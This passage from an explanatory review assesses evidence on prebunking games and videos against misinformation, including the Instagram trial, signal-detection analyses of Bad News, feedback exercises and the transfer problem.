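The 50-second videos usually did better than the 20-second ones. Their effects on discernment in ratings of manipulativeness were 0.08 to 0.12. Among the 20-second videos, only the one on discrediting had a significant effect, of 0.09. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the short versions in only three of the countries, and results varied greatly between countries. For example, the scapegoating video helped people name the technique mostly in western and central Europe. Biddlestone and colleagues think this is partly because people further east already recognized scapegoating well without training.

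### The Instagram trial

The most striking result for emotional language comes from the Instagram trial. Earlier experiments had used simulated feeds, with mixed results, but these do not show what people might do in a real feed, so van der Linden and colleagues ran their trial in a live one. In February 2025, their 19-second advertisement reached 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. Between one and ten days later, some users saw a poll that asked which technique a fictitious headline used. In the trained group, 59.6 percent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent in the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 percent.

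The first difference corresponds to an h of 0.43, more than eight times the effect of the longer emotional-language video on YouTube. It would be surprising if a video less than a quarter as long taught people so much more. Several features of the trial's design could explain the larger effect instead.

Instagram allowed only one question with two possible answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". The control group scored significantly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so something must have drawn people to the wrong answer. They may have sensed that the headline was untrue and picked the option with the word "false" in it. The position of the answers could also have mattered, as the correct one was always on the left. Part of the trained group's advantage may then come from avoiding a confusing option, and its score was only about ten points better than guessing. The poll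 included no honest headline, so it also could not show whether the video made people see fearmongering where there was none.

The two groups probably differed before the poll as well. Instagram's advertising tools do not allow true randomization, so the researchers divided users by birth month and put those born in April, July or October in the control group. This is a sensible substitute, since birth month is unlikely to affect how well people spot manipulation. But the researchers then polled only those members of the trained group who had watched at least half of the video, about 12 percent of the people it reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. For a fair comparison, they could have shown the control group an unrelated video and polled only the people who watched at least half of it.

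The people who answered the poll were a small and unusual part of each group, 0.85 percent of those who saw it in the trained group and 0.34 percent in the control group. This difference suggests that the trained group contained more people who like to interact with such posts. Trained users were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues count this as a sign that the video changed behaviour, but the same difference between the groups could explain it.

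They acknowledge that testing only those who watched enough of a video often gives a best-case result. As a rough calculation, if the video raised correct answers by 21 points among the 12 percent who watched half of it and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, close to the small gains in the YouTube campaigns.

The result after five months needs similar caution. The researchers could not tell whether the same people had answered both polls, but thought it unlikely because the groups were so large. A longitudinal experiment can show whether individuals remember a lesson because it tests the same people each time, whereas this trial compared new samples from the same two groups. Only 244 people from the trained group took part in the second poll. Both groups also scored about six points higher than before, although neither had received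 another lesson. A change in who answered would explain that better than improved memory. The lasting difference between the groups could reflect a lasting effect of the video or a lasting difference between people who watch such videos and people in general.

### What speaks for each format

A game gives people practice. In *Bad News*, players decide which wording will work, see the consequences and try again. A game can also cover several techniques in one sitting. It suits a class or a workshop, where a teacher can make sure everyone finishes, and the *Bad News infosheet (2018)* offers guidance on using it with a group. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a five-minute version, with a new scenario, for people who have already played.

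*Human–computer interaction tools with gameful design for critical thinking the media ecosystem*, a survey of such games, warns that players who take the villain's role might come to sympathize with the character or even treat it as a model. The warning relies on research into other video games, so it is a reason to watch for the problem, not evidence that *Bad News* causes it. The survey cites *GoViral!*, the game about COVID-19, as an example of a remedy because it shows players the embarrassing results of spreading falsehoods. A trainer can do something similar by ending the game with a discussion of how the player's posts would have affected the people in them.

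Videos are better than games when the trainer can't be sure people will set aside time. A video needs no instructions, and every viewer gets the same lesson, which makes it easier to test. But it is hard to hold people's attention. Only about one in ten of the plays Instagram recorded reached the halfway point. In pilot tests, 14 percent of plays reached halfway for the version the campaign later used, compared with 5 percent for a simplified version. At the advertised rate of $8.25 per thousand showings, the campaign paid about 15 cents for each play that reached halfway, so a trainer should compare the cost per person who watches rather than the cost per showing.

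Moonshot recommends short videos partly because a 20-second video can run as an unskippable advertisement. The survey results give little support to that choice for scapegoating. The short version caused nearly as many mistakes on honest items as the long one and brought no measurable gain in discernment. To learn where the label does not apply, viewers may need the examples that the producers cut.

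For emotional language, the 90-second video has the best evidence of the lessons described here. Two large randomized studies found that it improved recognition, trust and sharing. A trainer with more time could reasonably show the video first, then have people sort new messages, including honest ones, some of which express justified anger, and give feedback after each. The sorting would add the practice that a video lacks, without asking anyone to play a propagandist. None of these trials tested this combination, so a trainer who uses it should compare it with the video alone.

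## Checking whether trainees became more skilled or only more suspicious

A trainee who flags more manipulative messages after a lesson may have learned to recognize them, or may be flagging more of everything. Comparing average ratings of manipulative and honest items partly separates these two possibilities. Psychologists who study perception and memory use a more exact method, signal detection theory, which gives one score for skill and another for readiness to flag. Several teams have recently applied it to experiments on prebunking, and they disagree about what the training does.

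### Two scores instead of one

The calculation uses a person's hit rate, which is the share of manipulative messages they flag, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of honest messages they flag.

In this theory, every message gives the reader some impression of manipulation. Manipulative messages give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and within each group the strength of the impression follows a bell curve. The reader flags any message whose impression exceeds a personal cut-off. A reader who becomes more suspicious lowers the cut-off and flags more messages of both kinds, whereas one who becomes more skilled perceives the two groups as further apart.

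To measure that distance, researchers convert each rate to a z score. This is the point on a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has the given share of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two scores are then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The statistic d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discrimination, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. A person who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The statistic c measures response bias, or how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

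Suppose a trainee, before the lesson, flags 60 percent of manipulative messages and 30 percent of honest ones. The z scores for these rates are 0.253 and −0.524, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. The table compares this with two possible results of the lesson.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After, if only suspicion rose | 72% | 42% | 0.78 | −0.19 |
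| After, if skill rose | 72% | 30% | 1.11 | −0.03 |

The hit rate rises by 12 points in both cases, so a test with only manipulative messages would show the same improvement for both trainees. Only the false alarms show that one trainee got no better at telling manipulative messages from other messages.

The difference between skill and suspicion matters most when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, the untrained person correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 270, so 18 percent of the flags are correct. The more suspicious trainee correctly flags 72 and wrongly flags 378, so only 16 percent are correct. For each extra manipulative message caught, this trainee wrongly flags nine more honest ones. The more skilled trainee also catches 72 but wrongly flags only 270, so 21 percent are correct. More suspicion could still be worthwhile if missing a manipulative message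 did more than nine times as much harm as wrongly flagging an honest one, but people can become more suspicious without training in rhetoric.

Discernment, the difference between average ratings, does not fully solve the problem, because it can grow when only suspicion has changed. It stays the same if suspicion raises the ratings of both kinds of item equally, but real changes are rarely so even. For example, a cautious reader who flags 50 percent of manipulative messages and 7 percent of honest ones has a d′ of 1.48. If the same reader lowers the cut-off for flagging and flags 77 and 23 percent, d′ is still 1.48, but the gap between the percentages has grown from 43 to 54 points. This happens because a given shift in the cut-off changes a percentage less when the percentage is near 0 or 100.

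When participants rate messages instead of just flagging them, researchers can repeat the calculation at every point of the scale. They first count only a 7 as a flag, then a 6 or 7, and so on. Plotting each hit rate against its false alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means discrimination is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Unlike d′, this measure doesn't require the two bell curves to be equally wide.

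Readers of this research have to check what each study counts as a hit. Many misinformation researchers treat truth as the signal, so a hit is calling a true item true and a false alarm is calling a fake item true. Growing suspicion then lowers both rates, which they call "more conservative" responding. With this coding, the suspicious trainee in the table would go from 70 percent hits and 40 percent false alarms to 58 and 28 percent. The d′ would stay at 0.78, but c would move from −0.14 to 0.19, the reverse of the change in the table. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the registered plan for a meta-analysis, uses this coding and so treats a positive c as a sign of scepticism.

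### The case that *Bad News* only makes players suspicious

The dispute began with *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023). The researchers looked for experiments on games against fake news in which people had rated both true and fake items and for which the raw data were available. Five papers qualified, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, with a total of 17,867 participants. Participants had rated items before and after playing, and most control groups had played Tetris instead. The researchers calculated each person's area under the ROC curve and a separate index of bias, then averaged the changes across eight trained groups and five control groups.

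| Change from before to after (Cohen's d) | Trained groups | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Trained players improved at telling true items from fake ones, but untrained people improved about half as much, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Trained players' suspicion increased much more than the control groups' did, and that difference was statistically significant.

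The evidence about suspicion is stronger than the evidence about skill. Judging from the reported statistics, the estimated 0.08 improvement in discrimination has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the games might have made discrimination slightly worse or improved it by nearly 0.4. The title's flat claim that the games do not improve discrimination is therefore too strong. Half of the trained groups also came from experiments without their own control group, so the comparison is partly between different experiments with different headlines.

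Basol and colleagues reported in 2020 that players got better at spotting techniques, but data from the same trial can also support the opposite conclusion. Participants also rated three true tweets, which the published analysis left out. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included these, the area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among those who played Tetris. Neither change was significant. The index of suspicion, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24 with *Bad News* and from 0.03 to 0.07 with Tetris.

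Discrimination did improve in the largest data set, which covered 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The two true ones reported major news events, so hardly anyone doubted them before or after the game, while the three fake ones were invented and left room for doubt. A general increase in suspicion would then lower belief in the fake headlines without affecting belief in the true ones, which would look like greater skill. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it on those data because the study had no control group.

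### Replications in Canada and India

The 2020 trial used only three true tweets, too few to show much about how people judge true ones. Graham and colleagues therefore used eight true and 24 false tweets in a replication run by four teams of students at the University of Victoria. Across the teams, 353 undergraduates rated how true or accurate the tweets were, played *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the same tweets again. After *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, which confirms the original finding, but belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51.

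The ROC analysis showed no improvement in discrimination between true and false tweets. After the games, the data were about eight times as likely if *Bad News* had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. The comparison of average ratings was less decisive. Graham and colleagues calculate that even if the game had lowered belief only in false tweets, they would have had roughly a 50 percent chance of detecting this with their sample. They therefore do not claim that belief in true and false tweets fell equally, but they have much stronger evidence that belief in true tweets fell.

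Graham and colleagues found that after the game, ratings fell most for tweets that participants had at first considered true, rather than those they were unsure about, even when the tweets really were true. This may be partly because high ratings have further to fall, but participants still became less confident in correct beliefs.

An Indian study, by contrast, suggested that trainees became more skilled. Iyengar and colleagues had 1,002 people from Indian universities rate Indian headlines before and after playing *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the data and found that discrimination had improved by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in the other studies of the game. But the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. If the second set was easier, people would have improved even without the game.

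*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) had 150 Indian nationals rate the same headlines, but randomly varied which set they saw first. Discrimination, measured by the average area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. Suspicion did not change significantly either.

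The evidence that headline order explains the original result is weaker than one might expect. About half of the participants saw the headlines in the same order as in the original study, and their discrimination did not improve. If an easier second set had produced the original result, this group should have improved too. The results may instead differ because of the sample, the age of the headlines by 2025, or chance. Each test contained only two true headlines and six fake ones, so individual scores were very rough. Seabrooke and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30, so its result is evidence against a gain as large as 0.45, but it could have missed a small one.

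### What the added suspicion consists of

Neither d′ nor c shows why players become more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe two possible reasons. Players may see the same evidence in each item as before but demand more of it before they call the item reliable. Or the items may look worse to them, because they might imagine manipulation where there is none or correctly notice emotional or polarizing language in true news, since reputable newspapers use it too.

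These possibilities call for different corrections. People who have become stricter about everything may only need a reminder that most messages are honest. People who imagine techniques need practice with honest examples. People who correctly notice loaded wording in a true report have learned the lesson but wrongly treat the wording as proof that the report is false. A trainer can tell these groups apart by asking participants to point to the words that made them suspicious.

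The tests may also create some of the suspicion. In most of the *Bad News* studies, fake items greatly outnumbered true ones. Participants may notice that "fake" is usually the right answer and choose it more often in the second round. This could explain why control groups also became slightly more suspicious. It can't explain the whole effect, because people who played Tetris saw the same mix. The *Go Viral!* study also used equal numbers of true and fake items and still found more suspicion among players.

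### A larger analysis with the opposite result

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It reports that both games and videos consistently improve people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Its hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the effect in each experiment and the average effect together, so that imprecise results have less influence.

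Simchon and colleagues' finding on discrimination conflicts less with the earlier re-analysis than the two titles suggest. A small improvement would fall well within the earlier margin of error, and a larger collection of experiments has a better chance of detecting it. The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear increase, and Simchon and colleagues found none. Simchon and colleagues included videos, which might raise suspicion less than a game that has the player act as a manipulator, but they also report no increase for games alone.

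The disagreement may also come from who ran the experiments. Sander van der Linden, who helped develop *Bad News* and the videos, co-wrote the meta-analysis. His group produced much of the published evidence on inoculation, so the meta-analysis probably depends heavily on its data. That does not make the result wrong, and the critics relied on the same group, since van der Linden co-wrote all five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed. But pooling experiments can't correct for weaknesses they share. If one group reuses a set of headlines that happens to favour its training, adding more participants makes the average more precise but not more accurate.

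Other meta-analyses don't yet settle the matter. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations, but it relied on average ratings, which don't separate skill from bias. Seabrooke and colleagues add that in the studies included in both Lu's meta-analysis and the critics' re-analysis, the training mostly lowered how credible people found real news. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* does separate skill from bias, and it covers several kinds of prebunking, including media literacy lessons and reminders to think about accuracy. But only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis received inoculation. In an extended analysis of 30,530 people, 4,177 did, and 1,466 of them also received feedback. These are small samples for judging inoculation compared with the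 37,025 participants in the disputed meta-analysis.

### Why tests of the same training disagree

The choice of headlines can determine whether a game appears to make players more suspicious, so results from a handful of headlines may depend as much on the headlines as on the training. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed, some players of *Bad News* rated one set of headlines before and after the game, and others rated a different set. Suspicion rose by 0.39 standard deviations with the first set and by a non-significant 0.07 with the second. Skill did not change significantly with either. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the more ambiguous headlines in the first set left more room for doubt. In another experiment, with a larger number of real headlines from the internet, they and Seabrooke found that the game affected neither skill nor suspicion.

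Scores can also improve without any training if the later test uses easier headlines. In the *Go Viral!* study, participants took another test a week after playing. *Go Viral!* players distinguished true headlines from fake ones better than before, but so did people who had played Tetris, because the later headlines were easier. Across both groups, true items were rated an average of 2.37 points higher than fake ones before the games and 2.98 points higher a week later. Without the Tetris group, this would have looked like a delayed benefit of *Go Viral!*.

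Results also depend on whether participants are asked to judge truth or manipulation. Graham and colleagues asked whether tweets were true. The 2022 video trials asked whether posts were manipulative, which matches the lesson much more closely. Someone who gives a true headline a lower rating because of its loaded wording loses points on a test of truth but gains them on a test of manipulation. The same training could therefore help people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones without helping them tell true posts from false ones. The question about manipulation is the right one for trainers who want people to recognize rhetoric, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence that trainees can detect falsehood.

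Even a small change in the question can change whether trainees appear more sceptical. In their survey of 12 EU countries, Biddlestone and colleagues planned a separate check for scepticism. They counted viewers as more sceptical if they gave both manipulative and non-manipulative items higher ratings for manipulativeness, or if they chose a manipulation tactic more often for both. The 50-second scapegoating video made viewers more sceptical by the second measure but not by the first.

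Both standards would count a person as more sceptical if their hit rate rose from 50 to 80 percent and their false alarm rate rose from 10 to 12 percent, even though d′ would have increased from 1.28 to 2.02. A rise in both rates shows that suspicion may have increased, but not whether skill increased too.

The claim that the original version of *Bad News* makes people better at telling true news from false is poorly supported, and any such effect is probably small. The evidence that it makes people more suspicious is stronger, but this effect varies too much between tests to be considered a fixed property of the game. The evidence for videos is better, especially in tests about manipulation, but most of it consists of average ratings.

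### Whether a little more suspicion does harm

The two sides also disagree about how much this matters. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting true information can be worse than believing false information. Someone who believes that 5G masts cause COVID-19 might damage a mast, but rejecting the evidence for vaccines puts a person's own health and other people's at risk. Seabrooke and colleagues add that most people see more true news than false, so even a slight loss of belief in true news affects many items.

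Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that these fears are exaggerated. They point out that someone whose rating of a true headline falls from 6.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale still thinks it very reliable. They know of no evidence that a short, humorous game makes people abandon well-established facts. They also cite a study by Hoes and colleagues, in which some interventions led people to question particular true headlines but did not reduce their overall trust in the media or in institutions. The same study found such doubts after media literacy tips, so inoculation is not the only training that can cause them.

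Their reply also cites British research in which regions where people were more susceptible to fake news had lower uptake of COVID-19 vaccines, while belief in real news was not related to uptake. These are correlations between regional averages, so they don't show what would happen if training lowered someone's belief in real news.

The reply is convincing for a headline that someone already rates at 6.5, but less so for headlines near the middle of the scale, where losing half a point can turn mild belief into mild disbelief. Most of the tweets that Graham and colleagues used, both true and false, were in this middle range. Trust in institutions also differs from accuracy, because a person can trust the press as a whole and still reject many of its true reports. The harm may be small for a casual reader, but it is larger when someone's job is to flag or clear individual messages, because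 every wrong flag affects the person who wrote the message.

### Giving feedback on honest messages

*Bad News* and similar games reward players for using manipulation but give them little practice in recognizing messages that don't use it. Leder and colleagues tested adding an exercise after the game in which players judged a few more messages, some of them honest, and learned immediately whether each judgment was right.

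In the first of six experiments, 191 people rated 12 posts, played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. After rating each new post, a random half learned whether it was real or fake, which technique it used, and whether their rating was correct. A week later, everyone rated the original posts again. Compared with people who had only played the game, those who had also received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03. Games without feedback usually do no more than lower ratings of misinformation.

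Some of that effect may have come from trainees learning how to use the scale, because the feedback showed 1 and 7 as the ideal answers and was positive only for ratings close to them. A second experiment, with just over 300 people, therefore compared three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after the game | Further change in ratings of misinformation | Further change in ratings of real news |
|---|---|---|
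| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus the technique | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating of 1 or 7 | −0.71 | +0.74 |

The figures are in standard deviations and compare each group with people who received no feedback. Showing the ideal rating had the largest effect, but Leder and colleagues admit that it encourages black-and-white thinking. Telling people only whether they were right still improved their ratings of both kinds of post. Information about the technique had no measurable added benefit, perhaps because it distracted people from judging reliability. A lesson that teaches people to recognize techniques would still need that information, so a trainer might first ask whether a message is manipulative, give feedback, and then ask about the technique.

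The other four experiments took place inside the public versions of the games. The exercise in *Harmony Square* had five headlines, three misleading and two honest. Players who called an honest one misleading received a warning not to be too sceptical, since "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The next table shows how average reliability ratings, on a seven-point scale, changed in two of these experiments.

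| | Misinformation | Real news | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* without feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

The rows without feedback support the critics. In *Harmony Square*, belief in real news fell almost as much as belief in misinformation. These figures come from a team that includes developers of the games. With feedback, belief in real news rose. This difference accounts for all of the extra improvement in discernment with feedback, because belief in misinformation fell less than it did without feedback.

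The ROC analyses show smaller gains. Discrimination improved by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square* with feedback, but by only 0.06 in the *Bad News* experiment in the table, where average ratings had suggested a gain of 0.30. In the other two experiments, both on *Bad News* with feedback, the gains were 0.19 and a non-significant 0.06, the latter on a test that psychologists had already validated. Feedback reduced suspicion more reliably. In Seabrooke and colleagues' comparison, the *Bad News* players in the table became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.16 with it.

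These four experiments were not randomized. Leder and colleagues collected data without feedback in one period and with feedback in another, or only with feedback, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The games also showed the test headlines in a fixed order. The two randomized experiments are better evidence that feedback works, while the public ones suggest its effect on skill can be small in practice. The developers have since added feedback exercises to *Bad News*, *Harmony Square* and *Go Viral!*, so a trainer should check which version a published result is for.

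### Learning from mixed examples

None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so the game may be unnecessary. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest inductive learning, in which people sort many examples of both kinds, get feedback after each, and work out the differences themselves. They argue that people already use knowledge they can't put into words. In an earlier study, participants told true headlines from false ones better than chance, even though they said they were guessing or following intuition for most of them.

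Seabrooke and two colleagues found that feedback exercises markedly improved people's ability to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones. News is harder because generated faces may share visual flaws, while false headlines need not share any visible feature. Leder and colleagues describe earlier results for feedback exercises on news as mixed. They also doubt that many people would choose to do a plain sorting exercise for its own sake. That is a serious problem for a public campaign, but not for a trainer whose trainees have agreed to take a course.

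Practice with feedback may work better for spotting rhetorical techniques than for spotting falsehoods, because a technique is present in the text itself. In a lesson on outrage, the honest examples would have to include justified anger. Otherwise, the feedback would reward trainees for flagging all emotion.

The final test should use new messages, about as many manipulative as honest, and an untrained group should take it too. If there is also a test before the lesson, half of the trainees should get the two sets of messages in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. Because a rate of 0 or 100 percent has no finite z score, researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of messages flagged and 1 to the total number of messages of each type before calculating the rates. Someone who flags all 20 manipulative messages then has a hit rate of 20.5 out of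 21, or about 98 percent.

Even 20 messages of each kind are too few to judge one person. A trainee with a true hit rate of 72 percent and a true false alarm rate of 30 percent has a true d′ of 1.11, but chance alone gives the measured d′ a margin of error of about 0.8. That is more than twice the improvement from 0.78 to 1.11 in the first example. Group averages are far more reliable. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing 100 trained people with 100 untrained people would have a margin of error of about 0.2, small enough to detect that improvement. To certify individual trainees, the trainer would need a much longer test or several tests on different days.

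## Getting people to use the skill when nobody asks them to

Most of the tests described so far ended with a question that told people what to look for, but someone scrolling through the news gets no such hint. Naming a technique when asked, noticing it unprompted and reaching a more accurate belief are separate abilities.

The false, angry message about the school's water accused "hysterical parents" of lying about lead. A trained reader might label it correctly in a survey, then forward a similar message the next day without thinking. Another might notice the insults unprompted and still believe that the taps are safe, because insults are not evidence about the water either way. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a technique is only a first step in resisting a message. Their one-question Instagram poll could not show whether people believed the headline.

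### The emotional-language video in a simulated feed

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people apply the lesson without a prompt. The researchers used Yourfeed, a mock social media site built for research. In four randomized experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through part of a feed, watched a video they could not skip, and then scrolled on. Some saw the 90-second emotional-language video from the 2022 trials, and the rest saw a video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The instructions told everyone to browse as usual and mark the posts they would like or share, without mentioning manipulation. The researchers recorded likes, shares and how long each post stayed on the screen.

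A preliminary study with 974 people and no video suggested that the site was realistic enough for this purpose. Negative posts held people's attention longer and got more shares, while positive posts got more likes, much as on real platforms. The four experiments differed mainly in what the feed contained.

| Posts shown after the video | Participants | Effect on sharing emotional or manipulative posts |
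|---|---|---|
| 80 real tweets | 953 | None found |
| 60 real tweets | 962 | None found |
| 60 invented posts, covering all five techniques from the 2022 trials | 951 | None found |
| 27 invented posts, with emotional language as the only technique | 966 | Sharing fell (d = 0.16) |

In the last feed, the video lowered the odds of sharing a manipulative post, relative to a neutral one, by about 20 percent. Participants shared roughly 12 percent of the posts they saw there, so a cut of that size would bring the rate down to about 10 percent. The effect is close to the d of 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues found in the laboratory, where posts did not appear in a feed, so the scrolling format seems to have barely weakened it. The other content removed the effect, since the third feed also contained clear examples of emotional manipulation.

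The video had no reliable effect on likes in any of the experiments. It seemed either to shorten or to lengthen the time people spent on manipulative posts, depending on which inattentive participants the researchers left out.

Wang and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the two feeds of invented posts, which also differed in length. For the mixed feed, they calculate that the data were about 50 times as likely if the video had no effect on sharing as if it reduced sharing. However, their method tends to favor no effect when the real effect is small. For example, one change in viewing time was statistically significant, yet by the same calculation the data were about 11 times as likely under no effect. The video may therefore have had a small benefit in the mixed feed, but a benefit large enough to matter to a trainer looks unlikely.

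### The transfer problem

Psychologists use the term "transfer problem" for the difficulty of applying knowledge or a skill in a new setting. Memory training is a well-known case. Practising memory exercises does not raise people's scores on intelligence tests, according to a meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite.

To apply a lesson on rhetoric unprompted, readers must remember it while doing something else, recognize that the post in front of them is a case for it, find the wording that matters, and then act differently. A survey question handles the first two steps by bringing the lesson to mind and pointing to a particular post, but in an ordinary feed readers must do both themselves.

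The feed with only one technique may have partly substituted for the question. The contrast between posts is hard to miss when every post is either emotional or neutral and the person has just watched a video on emotional language. Wang and colleagues suggest that such clear examples, without distractions, may also help people consolidate what they have learned.

Participants in the simple feed might instead have guessed what the researchers wanted and done it. Wang and colleagues doubt this because the video warned against manipulation in all four experiments, so its purpose was equally clear in each. This only partly answers the objection, because people may have been equally willing to please the researchers in every feed but could do so only where they could tell which posts mattered to the study.

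An earlier British experiment with 2,430 people was more encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), participants saw real misinformation posts on a simulated platform, and inoculation reduced their engagement with these posts more than tags marking posts as false did. Wang and colleagues point out that this platform showed each post alone on a static screen, so participants could tell which content to apply the lesson to. That explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different kinds of posts. McPhedran and colleagues chose posts that were misleading, whereas Wang and colleagues chose their real tweets for emotion.

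### What the real tweets cannot show

That choice limits what can be concluded from half of the evidence. Wang and colleagues took 240 tweets from a single day in September 2022, on subjects including politics, cryptocurrency, travel and religion, and used a language model to score how positive, negative or neutral each one was. They acknowledge that emotional language in such tweets is not necessarily manipulation.

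The video could have had no effect on the sharing of real tweets because people ignored the lesson, or because they applied it well and found little to object to. A reader who had learned the lesson perfectly would have no reason to be less willing to share a tweet expressing delight at a holiday or grief at a death. If the video had reduced the sharing of all emotional tweets, that might even have shown misplaced suspicion. The mixed feed of invented posts is more informative, because its manipulative posts were written as clear examples and people shared them as much as before.

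Sharing is also an indirect measure of whether people noticed the manipulation. Wang and colleagues did not ask participants whether they recognized manipulation or believed the posts, because asking would have drawn attention to the subject. Someone may have spotted the loaded wording and shared the post anyway because they agreed with it or wanted to make fun of it. The experiments show that the video rarely changed what people did with a post, but not at which step the lesson failed.

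### An attempt on the real Twitter

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 30-second version of the emotional-language video changed what people posted on Twitter. The team, which included several of the video's developers, ran two campaigns. They drew up lists of 967,640 accounts that followed users who had posted at least one tweet flagged by others as misinformation. Half of the accounts were meant to see the emotional-language video, and the other half a video about how children learn.

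The two groups' later posts did not differ meaningfully. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of each group's tweets with links led to an unreliable news source. But a privacy rule allowed the advertisements to reach only a random 30 percent of the listed accounts, and many of those never saw one. The team estimates that about 7.5 percent of the people they were studying could have seen a video. If the lesson had cut links to unreliable sources by a fifth among those people, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.470 to about 0.463 percent, so the campaigns could easily have missed a real effect.

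The findings are more useful as a warning about analysis. When the researchers compared different periods around the start of the second campaign, from an hour to several days, some results were significant and a few pointed in opposite directions. A trainer who measures behaviour should choose the period beforehand, because anyone who tries enough periods will eventually find one that shows success.

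### Adding a reminder about accuracy

Noticing a technique is not enough if people draw no conclusion about the claim. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this step in the five experiments that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized, published in 2024 as *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Training on emotional language helped participants identify emotional manipulation. Neither the training nor a reminder to consider accuracy helped them tell true headlines from false ones by itself, but the two together did.

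If emotional wording is equally common in true and false headlines, readers who start rejecting headlines that use it will believe fewer of both and be no better at telling them apart. A reminder about accuracy may help readers who notice the wording to set it aside and ask whether the claim itself is likely to be true.

In the earlier paper *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 American experiments and found that such reminders made people less willing to share false headlines about politics and COVID-19. The benefit was largest for the headlines that people sorted worst to begin with. The later finding that a reminder alone fails is consistent with this, because the later experiments measured belief and these 20 measured willingness to share.

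In the eight experiments that included attention checks, about a third of participants failed most of the checks. The reminder had no significant effect on the quality of these participants' sharing decisions. The researchers measured attention after the reminder, which makes the comparison less secure, but the result is unsurprising because people have to read a reminder for it to work.

The weakness of reminders as a remedy for the transfer problem is that someone has to deliver them at the right moment. Platforms could do this, but trainers usually can't. The exception is training for a particular job, where the trainer may be able to print the reminder on the form people fill in for each message, so that they rely less on memory.

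### Beliefs after twenty misleading messages

In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023), the question was whether a warning protects what people believe, feel and do. The 6,816 participants came from countries as different as Nigeria, Ireland and the Philippines. Most of them first read a short text warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to cast doubt on climate science and climate action. The text then gave one of six kinds of support:

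- the agreement among climate scientists
- the trustworthiness of those scientists
- the costs and benefits of climate action
- the moral case for it
- a question to ask about the accuracy of any information
- the pleasure of acting in climate-friendly ways

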